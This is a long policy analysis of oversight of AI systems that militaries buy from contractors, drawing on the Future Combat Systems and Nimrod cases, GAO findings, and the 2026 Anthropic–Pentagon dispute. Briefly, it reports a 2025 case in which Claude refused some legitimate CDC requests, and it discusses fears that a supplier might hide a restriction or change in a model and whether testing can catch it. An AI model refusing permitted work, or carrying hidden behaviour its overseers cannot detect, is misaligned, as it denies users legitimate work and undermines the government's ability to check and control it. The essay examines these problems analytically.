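By then the office was about to change its name. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the website of the new Super Intelligence Office named only two leaders: Cameron Stanley, who runs it, and Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI software for command and intelligence. An anonymous source said the Army colonel who had directed it no longer did, and that several other senior posts were empty. Classified staff lists may be more complete, but Congress and the public have lost an easy way to find out who is responsible.

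### A workforce the department can't count

GAO found in 2023 that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce, and that problem is also unresolved. The department had defined AI work roles (sets of tasks and the skills they require) but had not made anyone responsible for the remaining steps, such as labelling posts with those roles in its personnel databases.

In August 2024 the department told GAO it would finish the labelling by September 2026 and the wider work by March 2027, but that it needed more money. It had provided no further information by September 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that GAO's earlier workforce recommendations were still open in May 2026. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

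Without those labels, the department can't reliably count how many of its AI specialists are officers and how many are civilians. It also can't easily trace whether the people who left the CDAO went to the services, to companies or out of defence altogether. This makes it very hard to test whether moving experts into a civilian office improves oversight.

### France and Britain

France and Britain have each built a government body with technical staff of its own. Neither has a general power to stop a weapon.

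| Body | Where it sits | What it can inspect | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO (Super Intelligence Office) | Under the Pentagon's research under secretary | Department data and reports, subject to security rules | No specific power to halt a weapon; it sets policy and advises |
| France's defence AI agency | Under the armed forces minister | Systems it builds and military data it works with | It can hold back its own work; others decide on weapons |
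| UK AI Security Institute | In the science and technology ministry | Frontier AI models, mostly by agreement with their developers | No; developers decide whether to release a model |

France created its ministerial agency for defence AI, AMIAD, in 2024. It reports to the armed forces minister, and its first director, Bertrand Rondepierre, had worked at Google. The agency employs engineers to build AI for the French forces, and the ministry ordered a classified supercomputer so the engineers could train models on secret data without sending it to a company.

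If AMIAD had retrained the drone, the French minister could ask the people who chose the images. They would know who had labelled the trucks, and no trade secret would prevent them from answering. But they would also be judging their own work. A separate procurement agency, the DGA, tests and qualifies weapons for the French forces. Its testing provides some check if it has enough AI specialists to question AMIAD's results.

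The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its researchers test whether the most advanced general-purpose models can, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and they try to get round the models' safeguards. The institute doesn't have to deliver a weapon on time, so finding a fault counts as success. But it is not a regulator, and its access to models depends largely on companies' cooperation.

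The Ministry of Defence is responsible for weapons, and the institute doesn't oversee them. The institute might test a language model that later becomes part of military planning software, and the results would be useful to the ministry. But they wouldn't show how the model behaves once the armed forces have connected it to their own data, or whether a drone can tell trucks from armoured vehicles.

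## What earlier weapons programmes show about dependence on contractors

If the drone's twenty engineers stay at the manufacturer, the official has to learn about the truck errors from a company that wants the sale. Depending on companies is normal. In a 2019 manual quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Contractors*, the Pentagon said it expected every major American operation to involve "significant contracted support", partly because of high-tech equipment and staff cuts. A government can rely on a company for its drones and still oversee them if it can find out whether they work without relying on the company.

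### How a buyer loses the ability to judge

An "intelligent customer" is a buyer with enough technical knowledge of its own to specify, question and judge what a supplier delivers. An intelligent customer for the drone would need to know that retraining can increase the errors on trucks, and have someone who could design a test for that or find the flaws in the manufacturer's test. It wouldn't need to be able to retrain the model itself.

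A service can lose this ability through decisions that each look sensible. It hires the manufacturer to maintain the drone's software, because the manufacturer wrote it. The service's own engineers now mostly read reports, so the best ones leave, and the service saves money by not replacing them. When the service needs new requirements, only the manufacturer knows what is feasible, so the manufacturer drafts them and also designs the tests, which have to match them. The service may then have complete documentation for the drone but no one on staff who can tell whether it is correct.

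By the early 2000s the American and British defence ministries had both lost many specialists. The Pentagon's civilian workforce shrank by an estimated 38% between 1989 and 2002, and much of the loss was among staff who manage weapons purchases, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007). In Britain, an official inquiry found that the ministry had become less able to act as an intelligent customer. BAFF's *Nimrod Review*, an armed forces association's summary of the inquiry, lists related weaknesses, including undervalued engineers, two-year postings and fading skills.

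### Future Combat Systems

In 2003 the US Army set out to replace most of its combat equipment at once. Its Future Combat Systems programme combined 14 major crewed and uncrewed weapon systems with a new information network. Software would control an estimated 95% of their performance, and by 2007 the Army expected to need 63 million lines of code. The original schedule allowed about five and a half years, less than a single new weapon usually takes.

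The Army knew a lot about tanks but much less about software and networks. It therefore hired Boeing as a "lead systems integrator", a contractor that helps its customer define and manage a programme as well as building parts of it. Boeing brought in SAIC to help. On the team developing the network, the two companies had 28 people for every one from the Army. Even on crewed ground vehicles, which the Army understood better, the ratio was about 15 to one. Some of the people counted as the Army's were also contractors, so it had even fewer of its own employees on these teams.

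Boeing helped make many decisions that affected its own work. It wrote the operating software that every other system had to work with, and as integrator it awarded the contract for the soldiers' display software to another Boeing unit. It also worked with the Army to refine the requirements and jointly led the organisation that tested prototypes. Some Army testers worried that they could not test independently while working so closely with the company. A new contract in 2006 barred Boeing and SAIC from competing for further subcontracts, but Boeing kept the software work it already had.

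GAO compared this partnership with a more distant relationship, in which the government sets detailed specifications and checks progress periodically. Partners share information faster and can correct mistakes earlier. But a customer that has helped make a decision finds it harder to criticise the result. When the programme's cost and schedule grew in 2004, the Army attributed the growth to its own changes and paid Boeing its full incentive fee at the next evaluation. The Army may well have been right, since it had added systems and increased the requirements, but it was also judging a plan it had helped to write.

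Civilian leaders received several warnings. In May 2003 the under secretary for acquisition approved the start of development, although Pentagon policy required critical technologies to be mature and none of the programme's 49 was. The under secretary ordered another review to be held within 18 months, but it never took place. In May 2006 cost analysts in the defence secretary's office estimated that the programme would cost 24% to 43% more than the Army said. The office still let the Army use the Army's lower figure in budget requests.

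Boeing's superior knowledge can't explain those decisions, because an estimate from the defence secretary's independent analysts was available. The failure resembles the cases Friend and Weiner found in which civilian leaders did not act on independent advice. The analysts could show that the Army's cost total was too low, but they were less able to judge the engineering, because much of the evidence on whether the network would work came from tests that Boeing helped to run.

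Congress had less detail to work with because the Army reported mainly on the programme as a whole, even though each of the larger weapons in it could have been a major programme with its own reports to Congress. Congress eventually required a formal decision on the programme's future, which the Pentagon scheduled for 2009. That March, Federal News Network's *Off Schedule* (2009) reported GAO's finding that the Army had not yet shown that its critical systems were progressing. The Army then withdrew its witnesses from a House Armed Services Committee panel hearing, which annoyed the chairman. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, proposed restructuring the programme, and the Pentagon cancelled it that summer.

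Congress also restricted lead systems integrators in the defence act for fiscal year 2007, and a year later it barred most new contracts for them, starting in October 2010.

It is unclear how much Boeing's role contributed to the failure. The plan depended on technologies that didn't exist yet, and the Army might have failed with any contractor or with none. Boeing also wasn't to blame for every change. The crewed vehicles grew from 24 tons to as much as 29, too heavy for the transport aircraft the Army had planned to use, partly because the Army's own lightweight armour had fallen short of expectations. The Pentagon also disputed GAO's account and called the relationship with Boeing typical of a major weapons contract. The case is strongest as evidence about how contractors' work is checked. The Army gave a supplier a large part in testing its own work because the Army had too few people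 who could do the testing without help.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, serial number XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. Engineers had introduced the design flaws involved in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

The ministry had recently paid for a safety case for the Nimrod, a document that sets out what could go catastrophically wrong with a system and what its owner has done about it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ was the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

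The Review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations missed the danger. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire risk from the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004 it deliberately did not tell its customer how many remained. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team, which in the Review's words "outsourced its thinking", did not read them carefully either, and later classified the fire risk as "Tolerable".

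Crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base could have told BAE about the aircraft's history of fuel leaks. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that none of them helped draw up the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The drone's operators may likewise know when it confuses trucks with armour, while the manufacturer writes the safety file without asking them.

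Senior officers had also received a broader warning. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes a 1998 report by an airworthiness team about low staffing, declining experience and the strain of keeping an old aircraft flying. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that year as unsupported "crew-room level" comment. During the years of cuts and reorganisation that followed, the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the Royal Air Force, moved more work to industry and told its logistics organisation to cut costs by 20%. The officer who led the Nimrod team said he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a layer of supervision above him.

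The Review criticises individual company managers, members of the project team and two heads of defence logistics, but not ministers. A minister who asked about the Nimrod in 2005 would presumably have heard that its safety case was complete. That was formally true but nearly useless unless the minister also asked how many hazards were still open.

Little of this checking required rare expertise. Anyone who read BAE's reports could have counted the open hazards. Deciding whether the hot pipe was tolerable required an engineer, but an ordinary reader could have found that nobody had properly assessed it. A lack of attention therefore did as much damage as a lack of knowledge. The two are related, because a team with few engineers has fewer people who want to read such reports.

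Haddon-Cave recommended bringing safety cases in-house, with a major role for maintainers and operators, and calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Bringing the work in-house would not have been enough in this case. Haddon-Cave later described the safety case as "entirely outsourced", but the Review's summary attributes the third phase to the ministry's team, and that team made the fatal classification. QinetiQ's role also shows the risk of relying on an adviser's independence. The company was formed in 2001 from most of the ministry's research agency and had no stake in defending the manufacturer's work, but it apparently took little interest in that work.

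The government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, which Haddon-Cave welcomed in a December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*. It created an independent airworthiness authority, separate from the project teams but led by a three-star military officer. The regulator's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3* (Military Aviation Authority), still includes lessons from the mistakes made with the Nimrod. BAE responded to the Review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Most of the wreckage disappeared, but two accident agencies, one foreign and one domestic, had already confirmed the main findings of the air force's inquiry.

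### Is there a trade-off between competence and control?

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) offers a general theory of problems like these. Governments want highly competent outside experts, but more competent experts are harder to control, and tighter control reduces what they can contribute. If the official required a three-month review before each retraining, the manufacturer could not put a bad model into service unnoticed, but it also could not respond quickly to new camouflage.

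The theory predicts how a government will handle this from how strongly great powers are competing and how fast technology is changing. Rapid change makes a government depend more on companies, while strong competition makes it less willing to let them act freely. The four combinations lead to four modes of control, and Johansen and Kruck match each one to a period of American policy on autonomous weapons.

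| Geopolitical competition | Technological change | Predicted mode of control | US period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Collaborative capacity-building: government and companies pool their abilities | 1990s |
| Moderate | Strong | Soft regulation: voluntary codes and flexible contracts | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Strong | Moderate | Centralised capacity-building: government builds its own expertise | Mid to late 2010s |
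| Strong | Strong | Hard regulation: binding rules, monitoring and penalties | Early 2020s |

In the 1990s the United States spent about thirteen times as much on defence as China, and AI was progressing slowly. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked with universities and companies, but one of the first attempts at a fully autonomous loitering weapon was cancelled. Machine learning then improved quickly, and the government mostly encouraged companies to develop the technology themselves. DARPA offered prizes for self-driving vehicles, and technology firms wrote their own principles for AI. Johansen and Kruck place Future Combat Systems in this later period, as an example of a military that could not turn companies' expertise into working weapons.

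By 2015 the American lead over China in defence spending had shrunk to a factor of 3.7. The Pentagon put more money into its own laboratories and created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but struggled to hire people whom companies also wanted. The Navy repeatedly changed the requirements for a combat drone and ended up with one for refuelling other aircraft. In the early 2020s the government bought more from companies and also restricted them more. It limited exports of AI chips to China, banned agencies from buying Chinese drones and tightened the testing of its own drones.

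The evidence for the theory is limited. Johansen and Kruck studied one country, and each combination of conditions occurs only once, so they could test each prediction only once. They expect similar patterns in Britain, Israel and India but did not test this. The Nimrod, a British aircraft that first entered service in 1969, fits the theory poorly. Britain handed work on it to BAE largely to save money and reorganise the ministry, and ended up with neither competence nor control.

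Johansen and Kruck's dating of technological change is also questionable. They call the change moderate in the second half of the 2010s, citing a plateau in AI patents and steady growth in the computing power used for training. They say it became much faster in the early 2020s, with computing power doubling every 3.4 months. But OpenAI published that rate in 2018, for the largest training runs since 2012. An AI program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and a year later Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If change was already rapid, the theory implies that hard regulation should have arrived several years earlier than it did.

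### Kinds of control, and the test of 2025 and 2026

A government may gain one kind of control over force while losing another. The political scientist Deborah Avant distinguished three kinds in *The Market for Force* (2005), her study of companies that guard, train and support armed forces. Functional control concerns whether the force is capable and does its job, political control concerns who decides how it is used, and social control concerns whether its use fits a society's values, including the law of war. Avant argued that hiring companies tends to shift political control rather than simply reduce it, often from legislatures to the executive, because a president can use a contractor with less public debate than deploying troops would cause.

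For the drone, functional control includes knowing how often it hits civilian trucks. Political control covers who may approve the drone and who may change its software, and social control covers whether that rate is acceptable. A contract could give the government complete political control over the drone even if nobody in government understands its faults.

This helps explain the years after Johansen and Kruck's study ends. The theory predicts hard regulation in 2025 and 2026, because competition with China was still strong and AI was advancing faster than ever. That prediction was partly right, since the White House's rule against unapproved changes to military AI, Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" and the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were all attempts to increase the government's control over suppliers.

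But hard regulation, as Johansen and Kruck define it, also includes monitoring whether companies comply. Policy moved away from such monitoring, since Hegseth's AI strategy put speed ahead of testing and most of the CDAO's Responsible AI posts were vacant. In Avant's terms, the government tightened its political control over suppliers while loosening its functional control over what they supplied. None of the theory's four modes fits this combination very well, because hard regulation pairs strict rules with strong monitoring.

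The timing also fits the theory poorly. Johansen and Kruck reject party politics as an explanation because earlier policy changes did not follow elections. But the loosening of 2025 and 2026 followed a change of president, and neither of their two conditions had weakened.

The government also shows signs of building its own expertise and capacity. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) reports that the Air Force validated its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture in February 2026. This is a government-owned standard for the software that flies combat drones, intended to let the Air Force replace one company's software with another's. It could make it more practical for an official to reject a supplier's software, since the Air Force would not lose the aircraft, but the official would still need some other way to decide which software to reject. Lieber Institute's *Compliance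 by Design I* describes an Air Force programme for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters as drawing heavily on newer companies, so dependence on suppliers continues.

### What contractors offer, and what contracts can do

One fair defence of contracting is that governments hire companies for knowledge they lack themselves. In 2003 the Army could not have written the software for Future Combat Systems itself, and GAO credited it with being candid about the limits of its workforce. The Army also gained from the arrangement. It could veto subcontractors, and it pushed for vehicles to share common engines and sensors, where previously each would have had its own.

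Outside engineers may also be franker, because they and the officers they work with don't depend on each other for promotion. The Harrier jump jet is an encouraging example. According to Cranfield University's *Design and defence acquisition*, it began as a private design, and government research establishments helped to refine it. The companies flew prototypes before anybody wrote a final requirement. The aircraft came in on time and on cost, and when it fell slightly short on manoeuvrability, the ministry and industry discussed the problem and decided that it wasn't worth fixing. The university's blog credits this success to openness between the two sides, but the government also still had research establishments with the expertise to follow the discussion.

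The Harrier suggests that a government with its own engineers can control a company better without making it less competent, which weakens the idea of a trade-off between control and competence. Johansen and Kruck would count those engineers as state capacity, and they are right that capacity is expensive and that the best people often prefer industry. But a government needs far fewer people to question a design than to produce one. Contractors aren't always cheaper, either. The average full-time worker supplied by Boeing and SAIC cost the Army about 25% more than a member of the government's senior executive service.

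Contracts can discipline a supplier if they reward the right results. The Future Combat Systems contract offered Boeing up to $2.3 billion in fees on top of its costs. Boeing could have earned about 84% of that by the end of fiscal year 2011, when the Army planned to complete its critical design review, but before most demonstrations of working prototypes. GAO had found that development costs in earlier weapons programmes grew by about 28%, mostly after critical design review. Boeing also received all of one fee of about $100 million, whose criteria included an updated analysis of how effective the force would be but did not specify what the analysis had to show.

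Nobody can promise to invent something on schedule, so research contracts usually pay for a company's best efforts. In Boeing's case, the Army also wanted the company to profit from development, so that it would not treat the work as a way to win production orders. Retraining a drone is different because the manufacturer already has a working product. A contract could pay for each update only after government testers had measured its errors in recognising trucks, using images the manufacturer had never seen.

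Buyers can best insist on such terms before signing, while they can still go elsewhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying military AI before the government awards a contract. Each system would come with a standard document covering its tests, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. The advocacy group argues that this would give the military and Congress a shared basis for deciding when to trust a system. The document would also make the truck errors much harder to leave out by accident. If the manufacturer fills it in, though, someone in government still has to notice when a failure mode is missing. Government checks have failed before, when the Nimrod team signed off work in which BAE had left 40% of the hazards open.

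## Who controls AI models supplied by companies

A contract can require tests of the drone's errors on trucks, but the manufacturer may own most of what the testers need. The same problem arises with the general-purpose language models that the Pentagon buys from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) cites Stanford research that found industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. The government is therefore often a customer, and its ability to inspect a model depends on what it bought.

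### What a supplier may hold

For the retrained drone, a manufacturer could keep five things from the official who has to approve it.

| What the supplier holds | What the official can't do without it | Step blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and labels | See whether the footage included enough civilian trucks, or whether the test reused training images | Checking the answer |
| Model weights (the numerical settings that training produces) | Keep the old version running if the company withdraws it | Refusing the new version |
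| Test results | Learn that errors on trucks rose from 2% to 10% | Getting an answer |
| Update schedule | Learn that the software is about to change | Knowing that a question exists |
| Definitions of targets and threats | See that the supplier has decided which vehicles count | Knowing that a question exists |

The people who label the drone's footage need a guide to what counts as a target, and its definitions are easy to overlook because they look like a technical detail. Suppose 15 of the 100 civilian trucks in the test are flatbeds, and the drone mistakes six flatbeds and four other trucks for armour. If the manufacturer's guide starts to count flatbeds as tank transporters, and so as targets, those 15 drop out of the truck test. The error rate falls from 10 in 100 to 4 in 85, or about 5%, but the drone would attack the same vehicles. An employee of the manufacturer has then decided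 that a flatbed is a legitimate target, which commanders and lawyers should decide under rules that civilians set.

The Pentagon's Project Maven involves such definitions on a much larger scale. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub 2026), traces the project to a 2017 pilot with Palantir, Google and other companies. The first algorithms picked out people and objects of interest in drone and satellite footage, and someone has to define what is "of interest" for such software. Maven now also uses phone locations, social media and radar, and the military has used it to identify targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

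Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon itself has the data it needs to check companies' proprietary systems. The Air Force's complaint to GAO about such models suggests the concern is justified.

### What GAO found in 13 purchases

GAO examined 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies, including four by the Defense Department, and analysed 44 related contracts and agreements. The sample doesn't represent federal buying as a whole, but the same complaints came up at every agency GAO spoke to.

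One problem was a shortage of experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said they had struggled to write good criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical expertise.

Another complaint was about rights to data and intellectual property. Technical data rights legally entitle a buyer to the designs, code or data it needs to inspect, repair or change a system. The government's rights can depend on who paid for development. A company that built its model with its own money has little reason to hand over the training data, so the government usually has to bargain for access.

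Agencies have often found out too late that they did not buy the rights they needed. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share an AI system's damage assessments with other agencies because they had not obtained the rights when they awarded the contract. Maven officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the programme, held a two-day summit on data rights with lawyers and contracting staff, but still wanted more training on the relevant clauses afterwards. A small drone office is unlikely to find data rights easier to manage than Maven, which is one of the Pentagon's best-known AI programmes.

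The government can also lose its chance to check a system when it buys quickly. Another emergency management team used an existing contract to meet a deadline, so it could not require the supplier to test the system after the award. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, got a chatbot it had not asked for as an extra feature in its maintenance software. These are civilian cases, but a drone manufacturer could add a new capability in the same way, and no official would have written a requirement to test it against.

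### Following one update

The lawsuits between Anthropic and the Pentagon have produced an unusually detailed public account of how a commercial model reaches military users. The account appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and comes mostly from Anthropic's own declarations, which the government did not rebut.

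1. Anthropic trains a new version of its model, Claude. It can't patch the old one as it would ordinary software, so the new version replaces it completely.
2. It hands the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, which builds it into a larger system.
3. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its responses with those of people and with earlier baselines. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.
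4. The Pentagon approves the model and puts it into use. From then on the model stays fixed, and Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

The contractor that builds the model into a larger system, often called the integrator, can change how the model behaves without changing its weights, by altering its standing instructions, the data it receives or the tools it can operate. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for software to direct drone swarms. Toh and Ayoub report that one successful entry, led by the company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken orders into instructions for machines. If such a swarm attacked the wrong place, the fault could be in the language model, the swarm software or a drone's image recognition, and each supplier might be able to show that its own part had passed every test.

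A civilian office could inspect an update at each stage, but it would need different rights each time.

| Stage | What the office could inspect | Rights it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer finishes training | Test results, samples of labelled data, known weaknesses | Advance notice of new versions and access to these records |
| Integrator builds the model in | Instructions, data sources, tools and the behaviour of the whole system | Access to the integrator's settings and interface documents |
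| Government tests the model | Raw results, including errors by type of object | Permission to run its own tests and share the results |
| Military uses the model | Records of inputs, outputs and operators' corrections | Ownership of the records and a right to keep the previous version |

The best time to inspect a model is probably during government testing, when it is finished and no unit relies on it yet. The developer's records could help testers decide where to look. Hegseth's 30-day target for putting new commercial models into use may leave little time for inspection. The Pentagon also runs the tests itself, and a civilian overseer learns little from them if the office that wants the model also summarises the results.

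### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and since March 2025 they have had special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's usage terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received similar agreements.

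In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon now wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft contract language for months. In January Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms for all of the department's AI contracts.

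When Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", according to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. Hegseth added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

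Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that current AI could not safely and reliably handle some uses. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

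OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a leaked memo, Amodei told employees that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater", though he was a competitor whose company, Anthropic, had lost the business that day. The Pentagon had also cleared xAI's model, Grok, for classified systems, so it had more than one alternative to Claude.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

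Anthropic had to challenge Hegseth in two courts because he had used two laws. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the steps in the appeals court.

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic asks for a review |
| 26 March | Judge blocks the measures for the time being | |
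| 8 April | | Judges decline to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Judge rules the measures unlawful | |
| 25 September | | Judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

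### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's case runs roughly as follows:

1. Elected leaders and their appointees decide how the armed forces fight, within the law.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself.
3. A supplier with strong views might also build its limits into the model, where the military could discover them during an operation.
4. The Pentagon should therefore buy only models that it may use for any lawful purpose.

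Anthropic agrees that civilians and the military make military decisions, but disputes that its terms interfered with those decisions. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and that Amodei offered to help it switch suppliers.

A restriction on one product becomes a veto only if no other product will do. Hegseth said that he had other suppliers, which weakens the claim that no other product would do. But replacing a model built into military software might take months, and Anthropic's own brief quotes officials who called Claude "far and away the best". A supplier that is hard to replace has influence even if it doesn't seek it.

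Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. That would have given Anthropic a say in operations. The company denies ever seeking an approval role.

The government's example of a model interfering with its work is from 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that anyone had caused it deliberately. The example still shows that a restriction inside a model can unintentionally block legitimate government work.

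### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case starts from what a developer knows:

1. A developer learns from training and testing where its model is unreliable.
2. Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and existing law does not deal with what AI makes possible in mass surveillance.
3. A company may decline to supply a product for uses it considers unsafe.
4. Anthropic may therefore sell Claude for most military work and withhold it for these two uses.

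Amodei wrote to Michael in January that the restrictions came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". That understanding has gaps because Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude. The Pentagon tests the model on tasks it plans to assign, so each side knows things the other doesn't.

The surveillance restriction depends less on technical knowledge. Anthropic's main argument for it was that the law had not kept up with AI, though the company also made a claim about reliability, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic may be right about the law, but its engineers have no special authority on that question, and Congress can change the law. The company can better justify this restriction by its freedom to decide what it sells.

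Claims about reliability also go out of date. At a hearing in May, reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". A ban based on one model's weaknesses could stay in place after newer models no longer have them. The two sides could instead have agreed on a test that Claude would have to pass before the Pentagon used it in an autonomous weapon, though someone would still have had to decide what score was good enough.

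These roles are easier to separate in the drone example. The manufacturer may know the new software's error rate on trucks, but that doesn't entitle it to decide whether the risk is acceptable in a desert with almost no civilian traffic. The official is entitled to decide that, but needs the error rate to decide sensibly. An "any lawful use" clause establishes who decides but doesn't give the official this information. Using the drone in that desert might be lawful and still be a mistake if the software is less reliable than the official believes.

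A manufacturer that refused to sell the drone for use near towns would take away one of the official's options. The refusal would also be a warning, and the official would be wise to find out the reason for it before buying from another supplier.

Punishing Anthropic may make such warnings rarer. The district court found that the government had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. In a court brief, 38 people who work at major AI companies said that the measures could chill professional debate about the technology's risks. Hegseth had also cited the other suppliers' silence in their favour. An engineer who knows of a weakness now has a stronger reason to say nothing, though there is no public evidence that a supplier has since hidden one from the Pentagon.

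### Can the Pentagon check a new model?

The two courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. They also disagreed about how well the Pentagon can protect itself from a supplier it distrusts.

The day before the designation, Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. In the California case, the government stopped defending that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that a future version might contain a hidden change. The judge replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to deploy it, and that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a change. She also found that Hegseth had not properly explained to Congress, as the law requires, why milder measures would not work. His six letters to congressional committees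 were identical and discussed no alternatives.

The law in the Washington case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust.

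Testing models protects the Pentagon better than trusting their suppliers. If its tests can find a hidden restriction, it can reject the model without giving the company a special label. If they can't, it is also exposed to hidden faults in models from suppliers it likes, and those suppliers' agreement to "any lawful use" doesn't protect it. The government can reasonably reply that a supplier trying to hide something is harder to catch than one that has made a mistake. Anthropic answers that a company intending sabotage would have signed the contract without objecting.

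### Open-weight models and government-run copies

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anybody can run a copy. If the drone used such a model, or if the government held its own copy of the manufacturer's model, the company could not switch it off or replace it. An official who found out about the truck errors could go back to the old version.

The Pentagon already had some protection from supplier interference with Claude, because Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model or enforce its usage terms by technical means. Anthropic's influence came from the contract and from its control over the next version. An open-weight model with a permissive licence would also remove the contractual limits, but the Pentagon would still depend on someone to train its successor.

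As of December 2026, the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones has narrowed to only a few months. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, however, and a department that fears hidden changes in an American company's model is unlikely to want to rely on them. American open-weight models are further behind. The gap matters little for the drone, because a small image-recognition model depends more on having the right footage than on the latest advances. It matters more for software that has to analyse intelligence or plan an operation.

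The weights also don't tell an official much about how a model will behave. They are a very long list of numbers, and developers who publish them often don't release the training data. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample said that the quality of a supplier's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. A government that runs its own copy has to provide that service itself, which takes specialists of the kind agencies told GAO they lacked. If the drone's twenty engineers stay at the manufacturer, they may be the only people who know of a reason to restore the old version, even though an official with a copy of the weights could do it.

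## How autonomous weapons are reviewed and tested before use

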